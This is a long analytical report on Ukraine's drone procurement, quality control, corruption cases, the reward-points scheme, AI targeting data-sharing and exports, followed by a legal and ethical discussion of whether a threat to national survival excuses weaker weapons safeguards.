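The agency also runs the online marketplace DOT-Chain Defence, which opened in late July 2025. A combat unit receives a budget and orders the models it wants, and the agency handles the contract, payment and transport. By May 2026 the catalogue held nearly 800 items from more than 200 Ukrainian makers, according to the ministry announcement *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military* (2026). The agency signs a contract with each maker before listing its products and pays only after the unit receives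 its order, according to the ministry's *Combat brigades received 500 000 items*.

Brave1, the government's defence technology body, gives developers grants to invent products, but not to supply them. It also runs an online market where units can spend points they earn for confirmed hits. Fedorov, then defence minister, said that about 95 per cent of drone units had joined the points programme (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026).

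Brigades can also buy drones with their own money, some of which comes from local councils. Councils also buy drones for brigades directly. Volunteer funds such as Come Back Alive collect donations and give equipment directly to units.

| Channel | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Procurement Agency | 2.4 million FPVs delivered | 333.6 billion hryvnias (nearly $8 billion) of drone contracts in the first half | Particle.news; Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
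| DOT-Chain Defence | 200,000 drones from late July | 485,000 items worth 31.4 billion hryvnias in under five months | Particle.news; Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| Brave1's market, paid in points | No figure | Orders worth 14 billion hryvnias, with more than 181,000 items delivered by spring | Interfax-Ukraine |

The 2025 figures come from *Ukraine Reports 3 Million FPV Drones Supplied to Its Armed Forces* (2025), a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. If its total of three million is right, roughly 400,000 or more FPVs were supplied outside both the agency's ordinary contracts and DOT-Chain. Brigades may have bought some of these themselves. The rows for 2026 probably overlap, because the agency's contracts include those that supply the marketplace.

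Lieutenant General Ivan Havryliuk, the first deputy defence minister, said in a speech that the ministry planned to make 70 per cent of its drone purchases through DOT-Chain in 2026 (*Lieutenant General Ivan Havryliuk*, ministry report). The value of deliveries suggests a much lower share. At the pace of the first five months, they would total about 38 billion hryvnias in half a year, or 11 per cent of what the agency contracted for. The comparison is rough because contracts run ahead of deliveries, but officials evidently still choose most of the drones.

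The difference matters for safety because a unit that chooses its own drones also checks their quality. Its pilots know which models lose their video behind a tree line, and they have good reason not to order those again. This check doesn't work for new models, which most need testing, because nobody has flown them in combat.

### The maker's certificate

A quality certificate has replaced the state's representative. The maker tests its own drones and certifies that each one matches the declared specification, is safe and works. dev.ua's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed the acceptance of drones and electronic warfare* presents this as quality control through the maker's responsibility, and a false certificate does expose the company to legal claims. Since March 2026 the maker has also approved the specification, so it can set a low standard, meet it and truthfully certify the result. The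 ministry limits this by evaluating a product before codifying it, but that evaluation can't show whether later drones have the same parts as the first.

In one alleged fraud, Ukraine's security service, the SSU, accused the director of a company near Kyiv of supplying FPV drones with video cameras and transmitters that fell short of the specification. The company had won a tender from the town council of Netishyn for 1,000 drones at about $395 each, and investigators say its owner stole almost a third of the money. The SSU referred to "thousands" of defective drones in its headline but mentioned only the 1,000 in its text. The director faced up to 12 years in prison but had not been convicted when the SSU announced the case. The SSU did not say whether any of the drones had failed in combat.

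Saving money on cameras and transmitters is a bad idea, because both the pilot and terminal guidance steer by the camera. If poor parts halve a drone's chance of hitting, the crew has to launch twice as many drones for each hit while Russian drones are looking for the crew.

A certificate would be little use against this sort of fraud, because the person signing it would be the one who had fitted the cheap cameras. An inspector who only counted boxes would have missed it too. But a useful inspection can still be quick. A buyer could take 20 drones at random from a batch of 1,000 and test them until they break. At $400 a drone, that would cost about $8,000, or two per cent of the price of the batch. If 30 per cent of the drones were defective, the chance of all 20 passing would be less than one in a thousand. If only five per cent were defective, all 20 would pass more than a third of the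 time. A small sample is therefore likely to expose fraud on a large scale but will often miss occasional faults such as a bad solder joint, which may not be worth catching in drones this cheap.

Officials know that control over production is weak. According to the state anti-corruption programme, the supply of defective weapons cannot be completely ruled out. By 30 October 2025, the authorities had carried out three of the 13 planned remedies, at least in part, and had not started seven, according to NACP's *Summarized general information on the implementation of the program measures*. A draft cabinet regulation of 2026 would define the duties of a state quality assurance body, building on a procedure adopted in April 2025. Ukraine was thus trying to strengthen state control of weapons quality in general while exempting drones, the weapon it buys in the largest numbers.

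For drones, the ministry relies more on combat results. Havryliuk admitted, in Odessa Journal's *Ivan Havryliuk*, that only some of the many available models were effective enough. In March 2026 Fedorov ordered officials to base requirements on battlefield data. The General Staff now lists the technical features it needs without naming brands, and a rating compiled from several digital systems determines which products the state buys, according to the ministry's *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made* (2026). The anti-corruption watchdog NAKO reported that Fedorov said this would end the "zoo" of ineffective models that soldiers had to modify in the trenches.

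The rating adds a check that Ukraine did not have before the invasion, and it measures how drones perform under real jamming, which no test range fully reproduces. But it works only after soldiers have used the drones. Crews now do part of the testing that inspectors did, and unlike inspectors, they may be at risk if a drone fails.

### Bribes, prices and audits

State control has its own weaknesses, including the risk of corruption. In August 2025 a unit of the border guard service sought drones, and one company offered them for 825 million hryvnias (about $20 million). The owner of a rival firm asked the first company's director not to lower the price, claiming that his own firm was bound to win, according to *USD 1 million for unimpeded supply of drones* by the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU). The director cut the price anyway and won. Investigators say the rival owner and border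 guard officials then demanded $1 million to let the winner sign the contract and get its drones accepted. Вакаренко (2026) reported in *НАБУ заявило про нові підозри у справі про $1 млн за постачання* that investigators added allegations of bribery and money laundering in September 2026.

If the allegations are true, officials used acceptance to extort money from the company that offered the better price. Taking the state's representative out of acceptance removes that opportunity for extortion, so the June 2025 decree may have protected honest makers as well as dishonest ones.

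When units buy their own drones, the opportunity for corruption moves to the units. According to NABU's *Corruption in procurement of UAVs and electronic warfare systems*, a National Guard unit paid nearly 10 million hryvnias for FPV drones in 2025, including an overpayment of more than three million. Without the markup, the same money would have bought over 40 per cent more drones. The bureau says the overpayment went to a group that included a member of parliament, a former governor of Luhansk region and the owner of the drone company. It also accuses the commander of a National Guard unit of taking a share of inflated contracts for jamming equipment. On 2 December 2026 LB.ua reported that prosecutors had sent the case against eight people to court. The court has yet to try them.

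Central buying does not guarantee honesty either. According to NABU's *UAH 254M drone procurement scheme*, officials at the state communications service bought Chinese drones in 2023 at 60 to 90 per cent above market prices. They once asked for a quotation from a company that did not legally exist until several days later. Investigators have since completed their investigation, which covers contracts for more than 5,000 drones, according to Радіо Свобода's *НАБУ і САП завершили розслідування щодо розтрати 254 мільйонів гривень*. DOT-Chain makes such schemes harder because the soldiers who choose a drone do not negotiate its price or pay for it, although a maker could still bribe a commander to order its model.

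Ukraine has continued to audit its weapons purchases throughout the war. The Accounting Chamber, the state's auditor, examined drone purchases from January 2024 to June 2025 and found that more than half the contracts broke procurement law. It put the shortcomings at over 77 billion hryvnias, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Problems with drone procurement*. A second audit, reported in the Accounting Chamber of Ukraine's *Procurement and Development of Weapons and Military Equipment in 2024–2025* (2026), covered all weapons. It found that the state had bought about 580 billion of 614 billion hryvnias' worth of weapons without competition and had sometimes paid more than the cost set in its own procurement list. It also found failures in quality control.

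Those sums are the total value of transactions that broke some rule, not money that anyone stole, and a contract can break procurement law and still deliver excellent drones. The government and parliament had amended the basic procurement rules 95 times under martial law, so some officials may have struggled to tell which rule applied. Both full reports contain state secrets, so outsiders can't tell how many of the failures concerned drone quality.

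The audits had some effect. During the first, the procurement agency paid 152 million hryvnias in contract penalties into the state budget. The agency also cancels contracts when suppliers miss deadlines. In March 2026 it ended overdue contracts for 8,826 Chinese DJI Matrice drones, according to StateWatch's *DOT's March procurements* (2026).

Some anti-corruption checks have grown stronger. Fedorov's order on battlefield data followed a study by the corruption-prevention agency, which found that officials had too much discretion and often requested drones by product name (NACP, 2026). The agency also reviews draft decrees, and warned that a proposed change to the drone-buying procedure could lead to abuse (UNN's *NACP has identified corruption risks in draft government resolutions*). Such checks are easier to defend in wartime than inspections that delay deliveries, because theft by officials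 leaves soldiers with fewer drones.

### Does anyone test the AI separately?

CSIS found that the Ukrainian authorities were codifying AI guidance software and the chips that run it as separate components, and setting guidelines for fitting them to drones. This was meant to speed up purchasing, but it would also make it easy to test a module once before manufacturers put it into dozens of drone models. Such testing would have covered few weapons in 2024, since the first purchase of 10,000 AI-enhanced drones equalled about half a per cent of that year's drone output.

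The public summaries of the 2025 and 2026 rules cover technical characteristics, quality, safety and working order, but list no separate test for AI. They do not mention how often the software picks out the wrong object, how it behaves in scenes unlike its training images, whether an enemy could tamper with it, or whether lawyers have reviewed it. The ministry may require such tests in codification documents or internal orders, and some developers run their own, as the Avengers team does with its separate set of images. But under the rules as summarised, a maker whose specification gives no error rate would not have to certify one.

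Independent tests are more useful because of how Ukrainian companies build their software. CSIS reports that they train small models on small sets of images, so that the models run on cheap chips, and often start from open-source software. A model trained on few winter images may perform badly in snow, and a flaw in a shared open-source component could affect several makers at once.

Combat ratings can fill only part of this gap. Suppose one drone hits its target in 30 per cent of flights and another in 10 per cent. After 50 flights each, the first will have about 15 hits and the second about five, so their ratings will soon differ clearly. But if guidance software switches from a military truck to a civilian car once in 1,000 attacks, the mistake has only about a 5 per cent chance of occurring in 50 attacks. It would take about 3,000 attacks to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Someone would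 also have to notice and report the mistake, and the drone may have lost its video link before impact. A computer can quickly test the software on 3,000 recorded attacks without endangering anyone, though the result depends on the quality of the recordings.

### What testing costs, and what it saves

A two-year approval process fits the second premise of the argument because it made Ukraine both slower and less effective. Molloy found that each side's countermeasures forced the other to adapt within weeks. A drone that entered the process in 2023 with a radio for the two usual frequency bands would have been nearly useless when it emerged in 2025, even after passing every test, because jamming had driven most crews to other frequencies.

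Peacetime testing makes more sense for more expensive weapons. A Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, the price of 10,000 FPVs at $400 each, and a country may own only a few hundred. A fighter aircraft costs tens of millions and carries a pilot. A thorough test programme costing $1 million would add 0.025% to the cost of 1,000 Patriot missiles, but it would cost two and a half times as much as 1,000 FPVs. It is cheaper to accept that some FPVs will fail and send replacements.

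This reasoning is weaker for software. If 50,000 drones carry the same guidance module, the same test programme costs $20 a drone, and any error it finds is present in all of them. The price of a drone is also a poor guide to the harm it can do. An FPV that drops into a field wastes $400, but one that explodes beside its crew or turns towards a Ukrainian vehicle can kill as many people as a much more expensive weapon.

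The checks that Ukraine relaxed were therefore not equally useful. Requiring the state to confirm a need before codification could block a good drone and did not test whether it worked. Sampling finished drones takes days but can stop a bad batch before it reaches the front, so the premise is false for that check, at least when fraud is a real possibility. Approving the specification falls between the two. It takes officials' time, but it is the natural point at which to require an error rate for AI software.

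The government made the state's representative at acceptance optional in June 2025 but kept the requirement to confirm a need until March 2026. If survival pressure alone had decided the matter, it should have abolished that requirement first. The order may reflect slow paperwork, or it may reflect the interests of drone makers, who gain from lighter inspection whether or not the country is in danger. When Ukrinform reported the June decree, the ministry had already signed a memorandum on quality assurance with the Ukrainian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs.

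## Front-line updates, reward points and shared battlefield data

Ukraine's lighter inspection of drones would matter less if makers quickly fixed the faults that appeared at the front. Combat would then replace testing on a range, and it would expose the drones to real jamming. But this works only for faults that someone notices, survives and reports.

### How a drone changes after delivery

Changes to a drone usually start with a complaint. A crew might find that its drones lose their video behind a certain ridge and send the maker a description or a recording. The maker alters an antenna, a circuit board or some code, the new version goes to the front, and the crew reports on it again. Software updates can reach drones that crews already have, but new hardware has to wait for the next delivery, which takes a week or more through the state's online marketplace.

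Molloy found that the cycle takes weeks. A change takes much longer to spread through the whole fleet. For example, the move away from the two usual radio bands took about two years, presumably because hundreds of manufacturers supply the army and crews use up old stock first.

Early FPV drones sent unprotected analogue video, usually on one main frequency. An enemy soldier who knew the frequency could tune a portable receiver to it, watch the pilot's video and work out what the drone was about to hit. Makers then moved to digital links, which are harder to intercept. Molloy concludes that these have largely fixed the weakness, although the contest between drone crews and jammers continues.

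Speed matters because each fix works for only a short time. Suppose Russia needs six weeks to counter a new version of a drone and the maker needs three weeks to respond. The drone then works well for six weeks in every nine, or 67 per cent of the time. A two-week test before each release would cut that to 55 per cent, but a one-day test would cut it only to 66 per cent.

### Faults that combat does not reveal

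When the enemy is watching a drone's video, the drone still flies normally and its pilot sees nothing wrong. If the soldiers at the target have left by the time it arrives, the crew may think they were just unlucky. An engineer with a second receiver could have found this weakness on a workbench in minutes. Makers probably knew about the weakness and accepted it because analogue video was cheap. A test might not have changed the design, but it could have warned the crews.

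Crews find some faults almost at once. If a new batch of drones loses video on half its flights, crews will notice within ten flights and lose only a few drones. But if a charge can explode while a soldier is arming the drone, crews may not learn of the fault until it injures or kills someone.

Frequent updates can make rare errors harder to find. If a drone switches its target to a civilian car once in 1,000 attacks, for example, the maker may replace the software before the error appears. The next version may still contain the error or add another.

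The maker may never learn of harm that nobody films, because a farmer who survives a strike on his tractor has no obvious way to report the fault.

Guidance software that has worked well can still have a fault that appears only when the enemy adapts. It might hit real vehicles for months, then steer toward a new kind of decoy the first day Russia uses one. Engineers can't predict every decoy, but if they try to fool their own software, they will find the simplest tricks before Russia does.

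The loop can therefore replace much of the testing of radios, antennas and batteries, but it is a poor substitute for testing target-recognition software. Makers could test that software without losing much speed by running each new version overnight on recorded attacks, especially those that earlier versions got wrong.

### Points for confirmed hits

The state gives crews a reason to film and report what they hit. Under a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, a unit earns points for each Russian soldier it kills or seriously wounds and for each piece of equipment it destroys. It spends the points on equipment in Brave1's online market.

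Euromaidan Press, summarising a Politico report, gave an early set of point values. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported two later values that August. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that officials doubled the reward for soldiers in the autumn. By then the values were secret, although Fedorov had mentioned 12 points for an infantryman on social media in 2025.

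| Target | Early values | August 2025 | After the autumn 2025 increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantryman | 6 | No figure | 12 |
| Drone pilot | No figure | 25 | Twice an infantryman, by May 2026 |
| Tank | 20 if damaged, 40 if destroyed | 8 if destroyed | No figure |
| Mobile rocket system | Up to 50 | No figure | No figure |

A destroyed tank at first earned nearly seven times as many points as an infantryman. If it still earned eight points after the autumn, it was worth less than one infantryman. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, told the Washington Post that the shift was driven by conditions on the battlefield. Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was sending small groups of infantry forward instead.

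Officials have since added rewards for snipers, army aviation and the mobile teams that shoot down Shaheds, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026). Units can also earn points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuation. By about mid-2026, more than 400 units had used points to order over 500,000 drones, the ministry reported in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. Their orders, including other equipment, totalled more than 33 billion hryvnias, or roughly $740 million.

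Each time a unit claims points, it must upload at least two videos to Delta, typically one from the attack drone and another from a drone watching from above.

The ministry called March 2026 a record month, with more than 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded and more than 151,200 targets hit. It credited the higher reward for hitting soldiers with "measurable improvements". But Russia was sending more infantry and fewer vehicles by then, so crews would probably have hit more soldiers even without the extra points. Emil Kastehelmi, of the Finnish military analysis group Black Bird, told the Washington Post that the casualty figures do not separate the dead from the wounded, some of whom may return to fight.

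The count of targets is hard to reconcile with the estimate that one drone in ten hits. At that rate, 151,200 hits would take about 1.5 million drones in a month, and even Zelensky's production figure is only about 830,000 a month. Bomber drones that return to base can attack many times, and several hits on one vehicle may all be counted. Cables and terminal guidance may also have raised the hit rate well above one in ten. But both the units and the ministry benefit from a high count, and outsiders cannot check the videos it is based on.

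### What the points reward and what they record

In April 2026 a drone from the Spartan Brigade, part of the National Guard, flew at a Russian soldier in a field. Its camera showed him throw his hands above his head and start to run before the video cut out. A surveillance drone filmed his body lying motionless. The brigade submitted both videos for points, according to the Washington Post, which could not verify the footage.

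Raised hands can be a surrender or a flinch. Additional Protocol I protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he does not try to escape. This man was running, and the drone had almost reached him before he saw it. The videos are in an official system partly because the brigade wanted reward points. They may not show whether the pilot had time to recognise a surrender, but an investigator could hardly start without them.

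The scheme therefore strengthens one safeguard, record-keeping for later inquiry, although officials designed it to reward hits. It may also discourage attacks that nobody films. The ten drones in Kokhanovskyy's reported test sent back no video, so a unit that used them today would need another drone overhead to film the attack and earn points.

A record is useful for accountability only if someone reviews it for that purpose. The scheme's reviewers confirm that a hit took place, but neither the ministry nor the Washington Post describes a legal check at that stage. Units also have no reason to upload a miss, a strike on the wrong vehicle or an attack that killed a civilian, so an investigator who searched only the claims for points would find mostly strikes that crews considered successful.

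A pilot who kills an infantryman earns 12 points for the unit, but one who holds back because the man may be surrendering earns nothing. Twelve points probably matter little to a frightened or angry pilot, but they matter more to a commander who needs the next batch of drones. Tying supplies to hits also favours units on busy sectors, whose pilots have the least time to look carefully.

Andriy Poltoratskyi, who commands a drone unit, described "healthy competition" among operators, groups of operators and even senior commanders. According to the news report *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, he said the competition stopped as soon as Russia attacked, when everyone did whatever best protected Ukrainian lives. His account is some evidence against the fear that crews chase points at the expense of the battle, but it doesn't address how they treat a Russian who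 might be surrendering.

The same method could reward restraint. The scheme already awards points for evacuation missions, and units can spend points on ground robots that carry out the wounded, as UNITED24 Media reported. It could also award more points for capturing a soldier than for killing one. Capture by machine is at least conceivable. In April Zelensky said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to a force of only drones and ground robots, though he gave no place or date. The current point values are secret, so outsiders can't tell how many points a capture earns, if any.

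### Opening the archive to partners

Footage from the points scheme also helps train AI. On 12 March 2026 the government opened its battlefield data to partners for this purpose. Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko called it an experimental project, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026).

Partners train their models on photos and videos in which people have marked the targets. The ministry's announcement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, cited millions of these frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. By August there were five million, showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft, including Shaheds. According to UNITED24 Media, the material includes attacks on soldiers and their attempts to escape, such as jumping aside or swerving a vehicle. In *Ukraine is now the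 world's AI war lab*, Ritters (2026) reported that the archive held more than two million hours of footage and was growing by five terabytes a day.

The stated aim is to make drones more autonomous. Fedorov said the data would help them find targets faster, analyse the situation and inform decisions, and he presented the exchange as good for both sides. Partners get footage they could not collect themselves, and Ukraine gets better systems sooner. Ukraine can also trade access to the data for money and closer security ties, as AP reported in April.

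Some data had already been shared before the March decision. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reported that the German company Lancelot Systems had trained its software on millions of videos, but did not say where they came from. Besides widening access, the decision may therefore have brought some informal sharing under common rules.

Partners train their models on a separate platform, Avengers Labs, without direct access to Delta's sensitive databases. Deputy Defence Minister Yuriy Myronenko said the platform's security followed American government standards and that large consulting firms audited it every year, according to Defense News (2026). Ritters says partners have "direct access" to the footage. Both accounts can be true if partners can see the video but not the databases behind it.

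Applicants must have no Russian owners or managers, no business in Russia, no presence in occupied territory and no sanctions against them. Accepted companies sign a licence with the ministry. The published criteria cover who gets the data but set no limits on what a trained model may do, although the licences or the full cabinet resolution might. This matters because a model can leave the platform even if the footage stays there. Its owner could then put it in a drone that attacks without human confirmation, and Ukraine might never know.

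"Walrus", the developer who works for Ukraine's National Guard, warned Euromaidan Press that the footage could reveal where units operate and how they choose targets. He also said that accurate labels mattered more than model quality and were the most expensive part of the work. A mistake in shared labels could spread to every company that trains on them.

The points scheme may affect what the models learn. A higher reward for infantry gives crews more reason to film infantry, but the scheme gives them no reason to film a farmer, an ambulance or a surrendering soldier. The ministry's list of what the data covers includes only military targets. Software trained on few examples of protected people may be worse at avoiding them. The archive surely contains some accidental footage of them, but people would have to find and label it before it was much use for training.

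Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August 2026. Its first project uses Ukrainian data to help turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that would protect British bases from "protestors and hostile actors", according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. A second project concerns low-power AI chips for drones and robots. Three days later, a defence source said that Britain was also considering using the data to identify targets (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

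Control over the data has loosened because more people can use it for more purposes. The formal barriers mainly protect Ukraine's secrets and offer less protection to people who might one day face a weapon trained on the data.

### Drone exports

The invasion at first made Ukraine stricter about exporting weapons. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) described exports as effectively prohibited since early 2022. According to Lawfare, the commission that decides on exports either did not meet or rejected every application. The ban was mainly meant to keep weapons for Ukraine's own forces, but it also kept others from getting the technology.

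Ukraine's restrictions on drone exports became harder to defend as the industry grew. Makers could soon produce more than the state could afford to buy, and they lobbied for months to sell the rest abroad. In September 2025 Zelensky announced controlled exports, saying the income would pay for more drones at the front. Foreign buyers also pay far more. In June 2026 a Ukrainian unit paid about $513 each for FPVs, while an American programme had set a price of $4,500 for drones with similar key specifications (Laichter, 2026, *Why Ukraine’s fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper*).

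The export commission resumed work in February 2026 and approved its first licences, according to Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine launches controlled arms exports* (2026). The defence and foreign ministries and three intelligence and security services must consent to each application before the commission decides. A cabinet resolution of 1 July added a faster route for countries that have signed a "Drone Deal", an agreement with Ukraine on joint production or technology exchange. If all five bodies agree and the product is not on a list of critical goods, the export control service issues the permit within 30 days, without a commission decision.

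The faster route still has restrictions. The importing country must give state guarantees, the buyer may use the technology but not own it, and any re-export needs Ukraine's written consent. Ukraine can refuse a permit if its own forces need the goods, according to the ministry's *The Government streamlines technology and weapons transfers under the Drone Deal*. The law firm CMS, in *Ukraine* (2026), called the procedure a controlled route rather than a complete liberalisation.

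After three months the new route had produced no permits, according to LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026). In September officials had still not finished the lists of critical goods and eligible countries. Exporters also objected to charges of 20 per cent on finished products and 30 per cent on components. Laichter quotes an industry representative's example of a Ukrainian sensor that costs $120 to make and competes with a Chinese one at $150. If the Ukrainian maker matched that price, the 30 per cent charge would leave it with $105.

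The older route was little used too. Industry representative Ihor Fedirko said in LB.ua's *Five flaws in Ukraine’s arms export decree* (2026) that companies had won at most ten small contracts in nearly a year of controlled exports. Controls even delayed drones bound for a Pentagon contest in Michigan, and one company's drones arrived on the morning it had to drive them to the test site. Greenberg (2026) reported in *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies force Pentagon to slow* that in October the Pentagon postponed the next round, to which it had invited 17 companies, about half of them Ukrainian.

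Ukraine has therefore loosened its export policy, but this has so far changed the procedure more than the number of weapons exported. The country has been much quicker to share data, perhaps because it can give footage to a partner without leaving the army short. Ukrainian crews cannot fly drones that are sold abroad, so the threat to Ukraine's survival has helped keep export controls in place. The state would have less reason to allow exports if it could afford every drone its makers can build.

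## Whether a threat to survival excuses weaker safeguards

The threat to Ukraine's survival helps explain what happened to several of its safeguards, but that doesn't mean it excuses those choices. Hoskins told UNITED24 Media that a threatened state will use whatever means it can, and that humanitarian law "to some extent, will always clash against that". The law is more flexible than this suggests, but the allowances it makes for desperate armies are part of its rules, and it permits almost no exceptions to those rules.

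One case makes the arguments easier to compare. A Ukrainian commander wants to stop Russian armoured vehicles from using a farm track behind Russian lines. Jamming there is so heavy that radio-controlled drones fail before their pilots can lock on. A surveillance flight that morning showed no civilians, and she believes they have all left. She could send a drone that searches one square kilometre for 20 minutes and attacks the first armoured vehicle its software recognises, but nobody could call it back.

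### What the law requires of an attacker

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of armed conflict covers them, as the UN General Assembly confirmed in its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The main duties are in Additional Protocol I, which binds both Ukraine and Russia.

The duty of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. It also rules out any weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. The commander's drone could meet this duty if its software rarely mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle. An order to attack any person in the area would violate it even if every civilian had left, because some soldiers might be wounded or surrendering.

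Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Harm to enemy soldiers doesn't count. In an area that is probably empty, a single armoured vehicle could well be enough to justify the attack. But the overall risk to civilians grows as such attacks become routine. If commanders send drones into 50 areas they believe are empty of civilians, and are right 96 per cent of the time, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one area still has civilians in it.

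The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. The duty therefore already allows for the danger Ukraine faces, since a brigade doesn't have to make checks for which it lacks the drones or people. But if the brigade had a spare cable-guided drone that could reach the target, the commander would need a good reason not to use it, because its pilot could abort the strike.

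Article 36 requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare to determine, before using it, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article sets no procedure and does not require states to publish the result, but it makes no exception for wartime. A reviewer of the commander's drone would want to know how often its software picks the wrong object, and might approve it for open country but not for villages.

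Software updates complicate such reviews. An update that lets a drone choose its own target arguably creates a new method of warfare, even though the drone looks the same. Lawyers could not review every weekly release, but they could review the few that change which decisions the software may make. Ukraine does not appear to have published a legal review of any AI-equipped drone, but few countries publish such reviews, so this is weak evidence that it has not conducted any.

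These duties apply to defenders as much as attackers. The protocol defines an attack as violence against the enemy "whether in offence or in defence", so this includes Ukrainian strikes on Ukrainian soil. The protocol also rules out any distinction based on the cause a side is fighting for. Civilians are equally innocent whichever army fires, and almost every government at war claims to be defending itself. On the day of the full-scale invasion, Putin invoked the right of self-defence and spoke of a threat to Russia's existence. If such a threat suspended the rules, he could have claimed the exemption before Ukraine did.

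After the Second World War, German defendants argued that military necessity had overridden the law. The tribunals rejected this, reasoning that the drafters had already allowed for military needs when they wrote the rules.

### The question the World Court left open

The best legal argument for an exception comes from the International Court of Justice's July 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether this applied in an extreme case of self-defence in which "the very survival of a State would be at stake". A government might reason that if survival could excuse using a nuclear weapon, it must surely excuse using a small drone that is slightly more prone to error than a pilot.

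The opinion does not support that inference. The court left the question open rather than granting permission, and the question concerned only nuclear weapons. The judges agreed unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons would have to comply with humanitarian law. The court also said that states must never use weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets. The judges split seven to seven on the passage about survival, which passed only on the president's casting vote. Three of the seven opponents voted against it because they thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance. The opinion is also advisory, so it is not binding.

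Critics object that in this passage the court confused a state's right to fight with the rules on how it may fight. If a good enough reason for fighting relaxed those rules, they would be weakest in the wars where both sides felt most threatened. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in her dissent that the court had failed to answer the question. Judge Carl-August Fleischhauer defended leaving the possibility open, because he thought neither self-defence nor humanitarian law could entirely displace the other when a nuclear weapon was the attacked state's last resort.

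Even Fleischhauer's reading wouldn't help the commander, because one strike on a farm track is not a last resort. An exception for an extreme moment would become a policy lasting for years if it covered every such drone on the grounds that thousands of them together might decide whether Ukraine survives. If the area is empty and the software is reliable, the attack may be lawful without an exception. The commander would need one only if civilians were likely to be there or the software was poor, which is when the attack is hardest to defend.

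### Walzer's supreme emergency

The American philosopher Michael Walzer made a moral argument for an exception in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), using Winston Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency". His main example was Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when Britain feared a Nazi victory and had few other ways to strike Germany. He thought the emergency might justify the early raids, but not those that continued after the danger of defeat had passed. Written out, the argument has four premises:

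1. People who take no part in a war have a right not to be attacked, and a better chance of winning doesn't override it.
2. Some defeats would be so terrible for a political community that preventing them can override this right.
3. Such a defeat is close.
4. Violating the right might prevent the defeat, and nothing else would.

Walzer concludes that leaders may then order the attack, but that it remains a wrong for which they bear the guilt.

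The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected to treating political communities, usually states, as a special case. Nobody may kill a bystander to save their own life, he argued, so it is unclear why a government may do so to save a state. Walzer answers that a community carries a shared way of life from one generation to the next, and that its destruction is a greater loss than the deaths of individuals. Coady thought this overrated states, and that any argument strong enough to excuse such killing by states would also excuse some terrorists.

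Even someone who sides with Walzer has to show that the defeat would be terrible enough. Walzer had in mind Nazi rule, with its mass murder and enslavement. The end of Ukraine as a state at the hands of Russia, whose leader denies that Ukrainians are a separate people, could plausibly qualify. Losing the rest of the Donetsk region would be a grave defeat, but it wouldn't by itself destroy the country.

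Ukraine best fit the requirement that defeat be close in February and March 2022, when Russian troops were approaching Kyiv. Drones that could choose their own targets were not available then. By the time Ukrainian engineers could build them, the front had slowed and the danger was now exhaustion over years of war. A long war can still destroy a state, but it leaves time to look for other means of defense.

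Britain's bombing also shows that leaders can easily misjudge whether breaking a rule will work. A British government study in 1941 found that only about one in three aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. There is even less evidence for drones that choose their own targets. If Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 test is accurate, ten of these drones hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

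Walzer was writing about deliberate attacks on innocent people, whereas the commander wants to hit a military vehicle and accepts a small risk to civilians. Walzer rejected a sliding scale on which an army may break more rules the more just its cause is, because it would gradually erode the rules. The same objection may also apply to the idea that a smaller wrong needs only a smaller emergency to excuse it. He also held that soldiers must accept some extra risk to themselves to reduce the risk to civilians. For the commander, this might mean sending another surveillance crew forward before the launch.

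### What a state owes its soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that commanders should not expose soldiers to a lethal risk that their task doesn't require, and so have a duty to use a drone when it can do the job as well as a crewed aircraft. He confined the argument to drones that people fly remotely, but it easily extends to drones that fly themselves. Ukraine conscripts many of its soldiers, and Russian units hunt its drone crews. A cable-guided attack on the farm track would need a crew within the cable's reach, while a drone without a pilot could be launched from farther back.

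The duty holds only if other things are equal, and they are not if the drone shifts the risk from soldiers to civilians. In 2005 the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin argued that a state fighting terrorism should put its soldiers' safety above that of foreign civilians outside its control, but below that of its own citizens. Anyone still living beside the farm track is probably a Ukrainian citizen, so even this argument, which is unusually favourable to soldiers, would not let the commander protect her crew at that person's expense.

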